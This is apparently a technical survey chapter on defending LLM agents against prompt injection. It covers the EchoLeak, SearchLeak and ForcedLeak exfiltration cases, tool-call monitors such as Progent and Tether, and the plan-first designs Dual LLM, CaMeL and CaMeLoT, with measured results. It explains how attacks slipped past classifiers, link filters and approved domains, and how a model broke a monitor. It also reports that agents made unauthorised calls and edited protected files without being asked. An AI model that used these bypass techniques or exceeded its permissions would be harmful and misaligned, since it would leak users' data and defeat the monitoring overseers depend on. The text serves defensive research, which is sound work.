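An attacker can steal data through a web page without running a script. When a page includes an image from another site, the browser requests it from that site's server, and the request contains the image's address. If an attacker gets the model to output an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains private text, that text ends up in the server's log. Microsoft (2025) explains that an image leaks data this way without any user action, while a link requires a click. Escaping rules designed to stop scripts can miss both, because images and links are legitimate parts of an answer.

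By June 2025, Willison (2025) had seen this kind of leak in a dozen products. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security group Aim Labs. An outsider emailed instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and produced an answer containing an image whose address held sensitive data. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically.

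Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study drawn from public reports, that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a monitor that checked only outgoing email would have had nothing to block. The attack got past three other defences that were in place.

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injected instructions | Keep the email away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
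| Filter on links and images in answers | Remove outside addresses | It recognised the usual Markdown notation but missed an equivalent one |
| Content security policy | Block images from unapproved domains | A Microsoft service on an approved domain would fetch other addresses on request |

The classifier was a guardrail, and adaptive attackers routinely get past guardrails. The filter and the content security policy were fixed rules outside the model, so their failure is more instructive. The filter's rule was incomplete. The browser enforced the content security policy correctly, but whoever wrote the policy had approved a domain without accounting for everything the service hosted there could do.

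Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of new options to restrict outside communication in some contexts. In its Copilot documentation, Microsoft says more generally that it removes unnecessary routes for outgoing data and requires user approval for actions such as sending an email.

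Reddy and Gujral argue that separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, for example, wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. They ran no experiments, and tagging would only add another guardrail.

Another proposal, signed image addresses, is more convincing. The application's server adds a cryptographic signature to the address of each image it has approved, and fetches only images whose addresses have a valid signature. The model can't compute one, so the server won't fetch an image from an address the model makes up, as long as the application never signs addresses taken from the model's answers.

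Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar leak that appeared in Copilot's enterprise search a year after EchoLeak. Clicking a link to a genuine Microsoft site could start a search of the user's own mailbox, and an image in the answer would then leak the results. The application neutralised HTML only once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it had already requested the image. As in EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it. Varonis advises developers to clean output at the moment of display and to review every approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by others.

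Approved domains can also expire and be bought by someone else. An article from O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform that let an attacker send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's approved list. The domain's registration had lapsed, and the researchers who found the flaw bought the domain for about five dollars. An application that loads no outside images avoids leaks through images, and an assistant that summarises email has little need for them. Links are harder to remove, because users often want to open the source of an answer.

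### Structured output and its limits

Developers often require a model to answer in a fixed format instead of free text. An application that pays invoices might ask for a record in JSON, a common notation for data, and supply a schema. The schema specifies the fields and what each may contain, such as text for the payee and a number for the amount. A developer can describe the format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it unless the developer also enforces it with constrained decoding.

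Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Let $x$ be the prompt and $s$ the answer so far. Software outside the model works out the set $A(s)$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

$$p'(t \mid x, s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t \mid x, s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid x, s)} & \text{if } t \in A(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

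When the model reaches the amount field, it can generate only tokens that can form a number, so an attacker's text can't make it write a sentence there. Every completed answer therefore fits the schema. An answer that hits the length limit may be cut off partway, and the application should reject it.

This guarantee covers only the form of the record, not whether the payment is right. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, imagines an agent whose user asks it to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. In one version, the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, and in another, an instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000. If the schema allows only one payment and the application runs nothing else, the agent can't make the extra one. But it can still pay the wrong person, because a record naming Mallory is just as valid as one naming Bob. Dongol observes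 that the attacker could also cause this without an instruction, by entering Mallory as the payee on the invoice.

Valid records can also contain text that is dangerous to the next program. A payee's name could be a script and still be valid JSON. An application that displays the name on a web page has to escape it like any other untrusted text. A schema can reduce this risk by listing the permitted values of a field, although an attacker may still influence which value the model picks.

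Structure is useful mainly because it lets ordinary software check an action. The O'Reilly article points out that a program can compare a number in a payment record with a fixed limit, whereas a sentence asking someone to approve an invoice needs another language model to interpret it. According to the article, a model can still extract the amount from an email, provided that software then checks the amount against the company's records and the payee against its register of approved vendors.

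## Checking every tool call before it runs

Tool calls have a fixed format, so a reference monitor can check each one before it runs, just as software can check the payee and amount in a payment record. The protection depends mostly on the monitor's policy. In one set of tests, a weak policy let through 27 of 33 attack variants, and a strong one let through one.

### From a proposed call to a decision

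The monitor takes over at the point where the application would otherwise run the call.

1. The application parses the model's output and passes the call to the monitor.
2. The monitor converts the arguments to one standard form. People can write the same email address with or without capitals and a display name, and a file path can wander through several folders before it reaches its target. Every spelling of a destination should get the same decision.
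3. The monitor applies the policy to the standardised call.
4. It runs the call, refuses it or escalates it to a person.

The tool should receive the standardised call, not the original. Otherwise the tool might interpret the original differently from the monitor and carry out an action the monitor never checked.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the third step in detail. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. The monitor checks the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and refuses the call if no rule matches. It doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same decision. After a refusal, the agent normally receives an error message with the reason, so it can finish the user's task some other way. A hijacked agent receives the same message, so the policy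 has to stop even an attacker who learns from refusals.

### Four policies for one email

Aljumaily and colleagues built monitors of four strengths. The table shows each type of policy applied to the agent that should email the Project X summary to the manager. The counts in the last column come from their tests on 12 tools, which also included file, web and industrial-control functions.

| Policy | Rule for the email agent | What still gets through | Attack variants admitted, of 33 |
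|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | The agent may search mail and send mail | Any email to anyone | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | The recipient's address must end with the company's domain name | An address in a lookalike domain with the same ending | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | Every recipient, in standard form, must be in exactly that domain | The top email, sent to the wrong colleague | 6 |
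| Permissions bound to the task | The manager is the only permitted recipient | A false summary, sent to the manager | 1 |

Each of the 33 variants would achieve the attacker's goal if the tool ran it. Many disguise an argument, for instance by adding a second recipient or using a path that leaves the permitted folder. The programmers kept the purpose of the rules the same but handled arguments more carefully, which cut the number of variants the checks admitted from 18 to 6.

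Permissions bound to a task limit the purpose for which the agent can use them. For this request, the agent gets a capability to write to the manager and nobody else, much as Hardy's compiler would have received a capability for one debugging file. Aljumaily and colleagues combine these permissions with a rule that limits where confidential data may go, based on labels that follow the data.

### Two real models behind the monitors

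Aljumaily and colleagues then tested the monitors with real models. The two small models mentioned earlier are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each worked on 13 simulated tasks, with 156 attack episodes and 78 attack-free ones per defence. A separate program examined the effects of the calls to decide, independently of the monitor, whether an attack had succeeded.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | User tasks completed without attack, 1.5B | User tasks completed without attack, 7B |
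|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Permissions bound to the task | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |

With permissions bound to the task, the monitor let through 2 attacks with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one, though both models usually proposed the attacker's call. All 14 attacks came from the same task, in which the user asked for a report on the pressure in a piece of equipment and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The agent had permission to write the report, so the rules about tools and recipients did not block the false version. Among the attacks the policy allowed, the success rate depended on the model. More than 14 attacks may have succeeded, because the judging program counted a report as false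 only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

Simple and hardened checks performed about equally here, although the hardened ones had let through far fewer of the 33 variants. The attacks were static and did not try different ways of writing an argument, so they never exploited the weaknesses that hardening removes. A developer who tested only with attacks like these would conclude that hardening the checks was not worth the work.

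The larger model completed almost as many tasks with the monitors as without them, and the smaller model completed more. Without a monitor, the smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of attack-free episodes. Permissions bound to the task blocked these calls, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 50% to 71%.

The low attack success rates for permissions bound to the task are partly due to the experiment's design, because the monitor's permissions were identical to the list of authorised actions that the judging program used. A company deploying an agent has to work out the permissions for each request itself, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

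### Simulated attackers and reviewers

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated persistent attackers, compromised models and human reviewers. The tools and monitors were real code, but a formula decided whether the model obeyed the attacker. The persistent attacker had up to 25 attempts per campaign, varied the tool-call arguments and remembered which versions the monitor had refused. The compromised model always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack in the collection. Severe actions include running shell commands and changing industrial settings.

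| Policy (simulated results) | Campaigns won by the persistent attacker | Episodes with any successful attack, compromised model | Episodes with a severe action, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or guardrails only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 31% | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions bound to the task | 8% | 23% | 0% |

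Hardening makes a large difference once the attacker varies the arguments. The first row is less trustworthy, because the simulation assumed that guardrails weaken with each attempt, and one of the real-model results contradicted this. With a detector and markers around untrusted text, the 7B model never proposed the attacker's call in 156 episodes. The attacker's estimated success rate over ten attempts was still zero for that model, but 38% for the smaller one. The detector faced only static attacks, though, and Nasr and colleagues' results give good reason to expect adaptive ones to get past it.

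A separate measurement on the smaller model contradicted the assumption that attacks can be ranked on a single scale of strength. Of six levels meant to be increasingly strong, the third succeeded in 50% of trials and the fourth in 4%. Neither problem affects the monitors' results with a compromised model, because that model obeys every time.

The simulated human reviewer initially catches 90% of bad requests. Each earlier request multiplies that chance by 0.93, so it falls to about 44% after ten requests, before accounting for tiredness from ordinary work. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of how people behave. With a reviewer and no monitor, a compromised model got a severe action approved in every episode because it could keep submitting requests.

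An approval budget sets a number of requests per episode, after which all further requests are refused. With a budget of one, the compromised model carried out a severe action in 17% of episodes. The rate rose to 37% with a budget of two and 98% with a budget of eight. So a budget helps only if it is very small, and even then it leaves much more risk than the monitor does.

Adding the reviewer to task-bound permissions helped only when it reviewed certain calls. Reviewing the most severe calls did not help, because the monitor had already blocked all the bad ones. Reviewing permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted data cut the share of episodes in which the compromised model succeeded from 23% to 9%.

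Aljumaily and colleagues also removed rules from the policy at random. On a scale where 10 is the worst possible harm, a compromised model caused average harm of 0.69 with the complete policy, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and 3.21 at 60%. The monitor made no errors in any of the three cases, so the added harm came from the missing rules.

### Who writes the policy

Some rules apply to every task, and people can write them in advance. A company may forbid sending customer records outside the company, and a developer may restrict the tools that delete things. Shi and colleagues let several parties supply such policies, which are ranked by priority. A lower-priority policy applies only to calls that the higher-priority ones have neither allowed nor forbidden, so a user can't override the company's ban by accident.

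*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which users or developers write rules for an agent. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The user has a son called Bob, but a new employee might have the same name. The rule applies before any transfer and requires the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. Other rules can stop the agent, run a prepared action or ask the model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider is only a guardrail, because an attacker may have misled that same model.

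AgentSpec intervenes only when a tool call matches a rule describing a danger, while Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing by default, but someone must then list everything the agent legitimately needs, which is hard when users can ask for anything.

Checking either kind of rule adds little delay. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for a programming agent whose tasks took 25 seconds on average. Writing the rules is the laborious part. They needed 25 rules to cover 750 risky programming scenarios, and they had a description of each risk to work from.

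### When the policy's author is a model

An email agent may need different permissions for every request, and no administrator will write a new policy each time. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes having a language model write the policy. Its system, Conseca, gives the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools and some context that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. The model writes the policy before the agent starts work, without reading any emails, and ordinary code enforces it.

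For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote a policy that allowed the user, Alice, to send mail to the company's domain if the subject contained "urgent". The policy forbade deleting any email. The model also gave a reason for each rule so that a person could check it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 office tasks. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 on average. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. The test used a single planted email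 and did not include an adaptive attack.

Keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy is better than asking a model to judge each call, because an attacker's email can't influence a model that doesn't receive it. But the developer has to choose the trusted context carefully. The prototype treats file names as trusted, for example, and in some offices outsiders can influence those.

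The model can also make a mistake without any attacker. In the published example, the stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work contacts, but the rule only requires the address to contain the company's domain name. It therefore has the same weakness as the simple argument checks. Someone who approved the policy after reading the reason would have approved a looser rule than the one described. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps software, to confirm that reasons and rules match.

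Permissions are harder to set when they depend on data the agent hasn't read yet. If the user asks the agent to do what the manager's email requests, whoever writes the policy can't predict the actions without reading the email. Shi and colleagues allow the policy to change as the agent gets more information. In their example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so a model proposes a wider policy. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model proposes a narrower policy that permits posts only to that account.

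Software then compares each proposed policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all calls that $P$ allows. The update is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and takes effect automatically. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if the new policy removes ten permissions and adds one. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. As a result, the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, whatever an attacker gets the policy-writing model to propose.

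The solver can establish that permission to send email is new, but not whether the user would want to grant it. Alice's list and an attacker's instruction both arrive by email, and following either requires more permissions, so someone still has to tell them apart. On AgentDojo, however, only 6% of updates expanded permissions, so few required this decision.

Shi and colleagues report that the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% without a defence to 2.5% with the initial policy alone, and to 1.0% with policy updates when the system automatically approved every expansion. Updates evidently prevented more attacks by narrowing the policy than they allowed by expanding it. With a careful human reviewer, the rate was zero. Three kinds of adaptive attack, including an automated search, raised the success rate only slightly, but testing how reliably the policy-writing model resists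 manipulation would require a search as persistent as Nasr and colleagues'.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern in its review of Progent, that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver's check addresses this concern only if a person or a strict rule examines the expansions. If the approver accepts everything, the guarantee depends entirely on the policy-writing model's resistance to hostile text.

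Models make similar mistakes when they write general rules. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules from a few examples, and the rules caught 87% of risky programs in cases o1 had not seen. They missed some programs because they protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones. For a household robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Newer models should write better rules. Still, an attacker would look for the unprotected files, so the rules may stop fewer than 87% of real attacks.

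### Why shell commands are harder

A call to "send mail" has a recipient field that the monitor can check, but a shell command may specify only a script to run, and that script could read any file and contact any server. The monitor can't reliably predict these effects from the command's text, and it can't run the command to find out because doing so may cause the harm it is trying to prevent.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) first runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files, write data or use the network. It then translates the recorded activity into 11 types of action, such as copying a file or uploading one, and checks them against the policy. Tether applies the changes to the real file system if the policy permits the actions and otherwise discards the changes.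 A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it, because an upload can't be undone.

One of their examples involves a confidential list of servers and a harmless status report.

1. The agent uploads the report to an outside site, and Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the server list over the report. Tether allows this too, but marks the report as sensitive.
3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command as before, and Tether refuses it.

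A monitor that examined only the command's text would treat the two uploads alike. Tether distinguishes them because it keeps labels on files, a form of taint tracking. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even when it can't confirm that any data moved. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks. They used the same 24 rules for every task but adjusted the labels and permitted destinations to each user's task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the model-based monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, which they ran on Claude Sonnet 5.

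| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Giving Auto Mode the policy made it more accurate on harmless runs, but it still applied the rules inconsistently and missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Most of Tether's false alarms came from agents editing protected files without being asked to, which an administrator might still want to know about. In 17 of the 74 cases, the agent had searched the whole disk and opened secret files, but Tether could not determine whether it had used their contents.

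The 100% figure covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Among the other runs that the team could replay, 28% in one collection and 22% in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted change to a program was malicious. Many of the rest involved databases or background processes. Tether can block these or ask the user about them, but it can't yet follow data through them.

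Sistla and colleagues also told a Gemini model to break through Tether on ten tasks. The model got past the first version in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, it never got through. Ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain, but each gap they found was an ordinary programming error that they could fix permanently.

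Writing the policy took several rounds of testing and revision with help from a language model. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

### Checking whether a value is plausible

A monitor that checks who may receive a value can still let a wrong value through, as happened with the false pressure report. Sometimes software has independent evidence it can use to check the value itself. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to agents that schedule maintenance for industrial machines. Such an agent reads sensor data and repair manuals, then issues work orders. An attacker could plant a false instruction in a manual or tamper with the sensor readings.

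ConfGuard first checks the estimate of how many operating cycles a machine has left before it fails. A machine that runs for one cycle loses at most one cycle of remaining life, and its remaining life never goes up. If a new estimate differs too much from the machine's recent history, ConfGuard sends the case to a person before the language model gets involved.

The second check concerns the decision. ConfGuard puts a margin of error around the estimate and applies a fixed rule to the resulting range. In the tests on jet engines, the rule was:

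- **Maintain now** if even the highest value is below 25 cycles.
- **Take no action** if even the lowest value is above 60.
- **Inspect** in all other cases.

The monitor refuses a work order if its urgency differs from what the range calls for. Suppose the range is 42 to 98 cycles, which calls only for an inspection, but a forged bulletin leads the model to order immediate maintenance. The work order may correctly list 70 cycles, so it would pass a check on that number. The monitor would still refuse it because it checks the decision to order immediate maintenance against the range.

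Arunkumar and colleagues tested the first check on 10,196 stretches of sensor data from simulated jet engines. On healthy engines, it cut the share of cases in which a covert attacker could cause a false alarm from 52.9% to 4.6%. The attacker could hide a failing engine in 15.1% of cases without the check and in none with it. The check sent 2.7% of untampered cases to a person. In tests with a Qwen3 model making the decisions, planted text never changed the urgency of a work order, because the fixed rule, rather than the model, determines the urgency. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, planted text changed the urgency 29% of the time.

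An attacker can do better by shifting the sensor readings gradually, so that each false estimate becomes part of the history used to judge the next. When ConfGuard compared estimates with only the last five it had accepted, this attack could still cause false alarms in 87% of cases. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that no threshold fixes this and that the monitor needs a reference the attacker can't influence.

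ConfGuard also leaves the rest of the work order to the model, including part numbers, the technician's qualifications and the date, so it doesn't stop an injection that changes only those fields. Arunkumar and colleagues accept this because they estimate that such an error costs $100 to $2,000, while an engine failure caused by missed maintenance costs $50,000.

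## Fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

A monitor that checks tool calls has to handle whatever a misled model proposes. Developers can also have the model choose its calls before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Injected text then cannot add a call, although it can still change the data that the planned calls use.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools, so an attacker who takes it over controls only its answers. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models and passes values between them by name.

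Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and call it VAR1.
2. The controller fetches and stores the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

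The privileged model handles only the two names, and the quarantined model does whatever reading the task requires.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on, because a fixed category name can't contain an attacker's instruction.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and its protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also trusts everything the user enters. It would not have helped the Anthropic employee who pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, because the privileged model would have planned the theft itself.

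### Finding Bob's address

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops the pattern further. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of such a plan:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them.
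3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If an attacker has posted in the channel, the interpreter still runs only these three steps, so the attacker can't add a fourth that forwards the whole channel to an outsider. But the quarantined model reads the attacker's post and may return the attacker's address as Bob's, even if the post merely claims that Bob has a new address. The third step then sends the message to the attacker.

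CaMeL's answer is to attach a tag, which it calls a capability, to every value. The tag has two parts:

- **Sources** records where the value came from.
- **Readers** records who may see it.

When the plan reaches a tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In the example, the Sources tag shows that the address came from the channel through the quarantined model, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients denies the call. The text "Meeting at 3pm" is not a reason to deny the call, because it was in the plan from the start.

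Readers tags protect secrets in the same way. For example, if the permitted readers of a calendar event are the user and the people invited to it, a policy can stop the agent from sending the event's description to anyone else.

The policy in the example would deny the call even if the address were Bob's. The tag records where the address came from, which doesn't tell software whether the address is correct. The user has to supply the address, approve the call, or keep a contact list that the policy trusts.

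Without such policies, a fixed plan stops only some attacks on data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that altered the values an agent relied on. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent running on GPT-5.2 and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL with its policies off. Turning the policies on lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because CaMeL's code dropped the tags from values that the quarantined model had extracted. Developers can fix this bug, but it shows how much the defense depends on a correct interpreter.

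### How much work CaMeL still gets done

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defense. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. With CaMeL, the agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Other researchers have since run CaMeL on the same benchmark and confirmed its security, but found it much less useful. In *Kairos* (2026), 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its policies enforced, and it completed 40% of tasks, compared with 87% for the undefended agent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of the released code completed 29 of 97 tasks, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

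The choice of model and the adaptations explain an unknown part of the gap between these figures and 77%. The policies clearly matter too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cites TypeGuard, a system with comparable rules, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. The 77% is therefore best read as CaMeL's result with one strong model, and a developer who enforces strict policies should expect a lower figure.

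### Checking the whole plan in advance

CaMeL checks each call when the plan reaches it. If the tenth call breaks a rule, the agent has already made nine, and some of them may be hard to undo. A check on single calls also can't catch a call that is missing. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent investigates alerts. The team requires that the agent never open an incident ticket and then forget about it. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule is

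$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{create ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve incident} \lor \text{escalate to response team})\big)$$

**A** means "on every path through the plan", **G** means "at every point" and **F** means "eventually". The formula means that whenever the agent creates a ticket, it must later resolve or escalate the incident, whichever way the plan branches.

CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks such rules before any tool runs.

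1. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram with one state for each point in the program and an arrow for each possible next step.
2. It marks each state with the relevant facts, such as which tool the plan calls there and whether an argument could come from untrusted data.
3. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, tests the rules.
4. If a rule fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan.
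5. The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the permitted number of repairs runs out.

The model checker finds that the third step of the plan to message Bob would use an untrusted recipient, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan before the agent reads the channel. The privileged model can safely read the explanation for the rejection, because no tool has run and the explanation can't contain an attacker's text.

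Some facts aren't settled until the plan runs, such as who will have access to a shared file, so CaMeLoT leaves them to CaMeL's ordinary checks. When it can't determine whether a value will be trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted. It also ignores the conditions on loops and branches and treats every path as possible. It therefore sometimes rejects a safe plan, which usually requires one extra round of planning.

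Nikolaou and colleagues first tested how much of CaMeL's checking they could do earlier. They could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as rules about plans. They then ran both systems on the 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, without injections and with almost no repairs.

| Result | Tasks, of 97 |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan, and it worked | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do the task | 22 |
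| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT let the task succeed | 9 |
| Only CaMeL let the task succeed | 7 |

With no attacker present, all 17 plans that both systems blocked were attempts to do what a user had asked.

The second experiment used seven rules for the security team's agent, including the one about tickets. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result confirms that the method works but gives little evidence of how often real plans break such rules. They also had Haiku write plans from four badly worded requests. In one, a hurried analyst asked the agent to skip the approval and cut a computer off from the network. CaMeLoT caught the bad plan each time, although the danger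 here came from the user, not an attacker.

A plan can follow every security rule and still not do the job, so the third experiment tried to derive rules from the user's request. For example, if the user asks for a password change if the transaction history looks suspicious, the plan must still allow that change after the agent has checked the history. Haiku correctly identified the required actions in 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. It filled in one of ten templates, and ordinary code produced the formula. When models wrote formulas directly, the weakest, GPT-4.1 nano, produced a fully valid set for only 12 tasks. In 20 hand-made test cases, the derived rules blocked every bad plan and passed every good one.

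None of these experiments measured attack success, so CaMeLoT's resistance to injection rests on CaMeL's design and on the quality of the rules.

### Six patterns and what each forbids

The Dual LLM pattern is one of six that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends to developers. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Each pattern enforces this by forbidding something that general-purpose agents can do.

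| Pattern | What it forbids | Example | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may not see the results of its actions | A shop's chatbot picks from a fixed list, such as "show the last order" | Trigger an action on the list, by influencing the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results may not change the list of actions | An assistant sends today's schedule to the user's boss | Alter the text of the email |
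| Map-reduce | One document may not affect how the agent handles another | A separate model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get one file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text | A quarantined model extracts an address, and the planner uses it by name | Supply a wrong address |
| Code-then-execute | The agent may not depart from a program written beforehand | CaMeL's plan for messaging Bob | Alter values inside the program |
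| Context-minimisation | The user's prompt may not stay in view after it has served its purpose | A car dealer's chatbot looks up an offer, then writes the quote without seeing the customer's demand for a discount | Influence the lookup |

Context-minimisation is unusual because it deals with a hostile user. The middle four patterns assume that the user's request can be trusted but that the data may be malicious.

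The right pattern depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by planning first, because an email's contents should rarely determine which actions it takes. The text it writes is still a risk. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, a hidden instruction in that email could lead the assistant to include private information in the reply.

A fixed list of tools may be too weak for an assistant that organises files, because the harmless-sounding commands for finding and moving files are enough to put a confidential document on a public drive. Map-reduce is safer here because a separate model looks at each file and can answer only with a category, so a malicious file can at worst end up in the wrong folder.

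Fixing the plan limits an agent more when its job is to answer questions from a database. The agent can write code that analyses the query results without any model reading them, but it can't look at the results, notice that they don't answer the question and try another query.

### When the plan depends on the data

The main limit of all these designs, as with the database agent, is that the planner has to decide what to do without reading the data, which isn't possible for many tasks. Alice's emailed to-do list, for which Progent had to widen its policy, is one example. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies three AgentDojo tasks of this kind, which ask the agent to read a file and act on what it finds. A rule that untrusted data may not determine such actions makes these tasks impossible.

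Branches help when the planner can foresee the possibilities. If the user wants a meeting added to the calendar whenever an email turns out to be an invitation, the plan can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and branch on the answer. The email's content then determines whether the agent adds a meeting, and probably the meeting's date and place. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls tasks in which untrusted data has to drive an action the deepest open problem for these systems. The usual remedy is to ask the user for approval, but repeated requests may tire the user.

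In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested branching plans with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Branching seems least likely to work there, because such an agent normally looks at the screen again after every click. Their agent wrote the entire plan without seeing the screen, and a quarantined model answered the questions in the plan about what was visible. The plans had to allow for browsers that were already open, pop-ups and clicks that missed.

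| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

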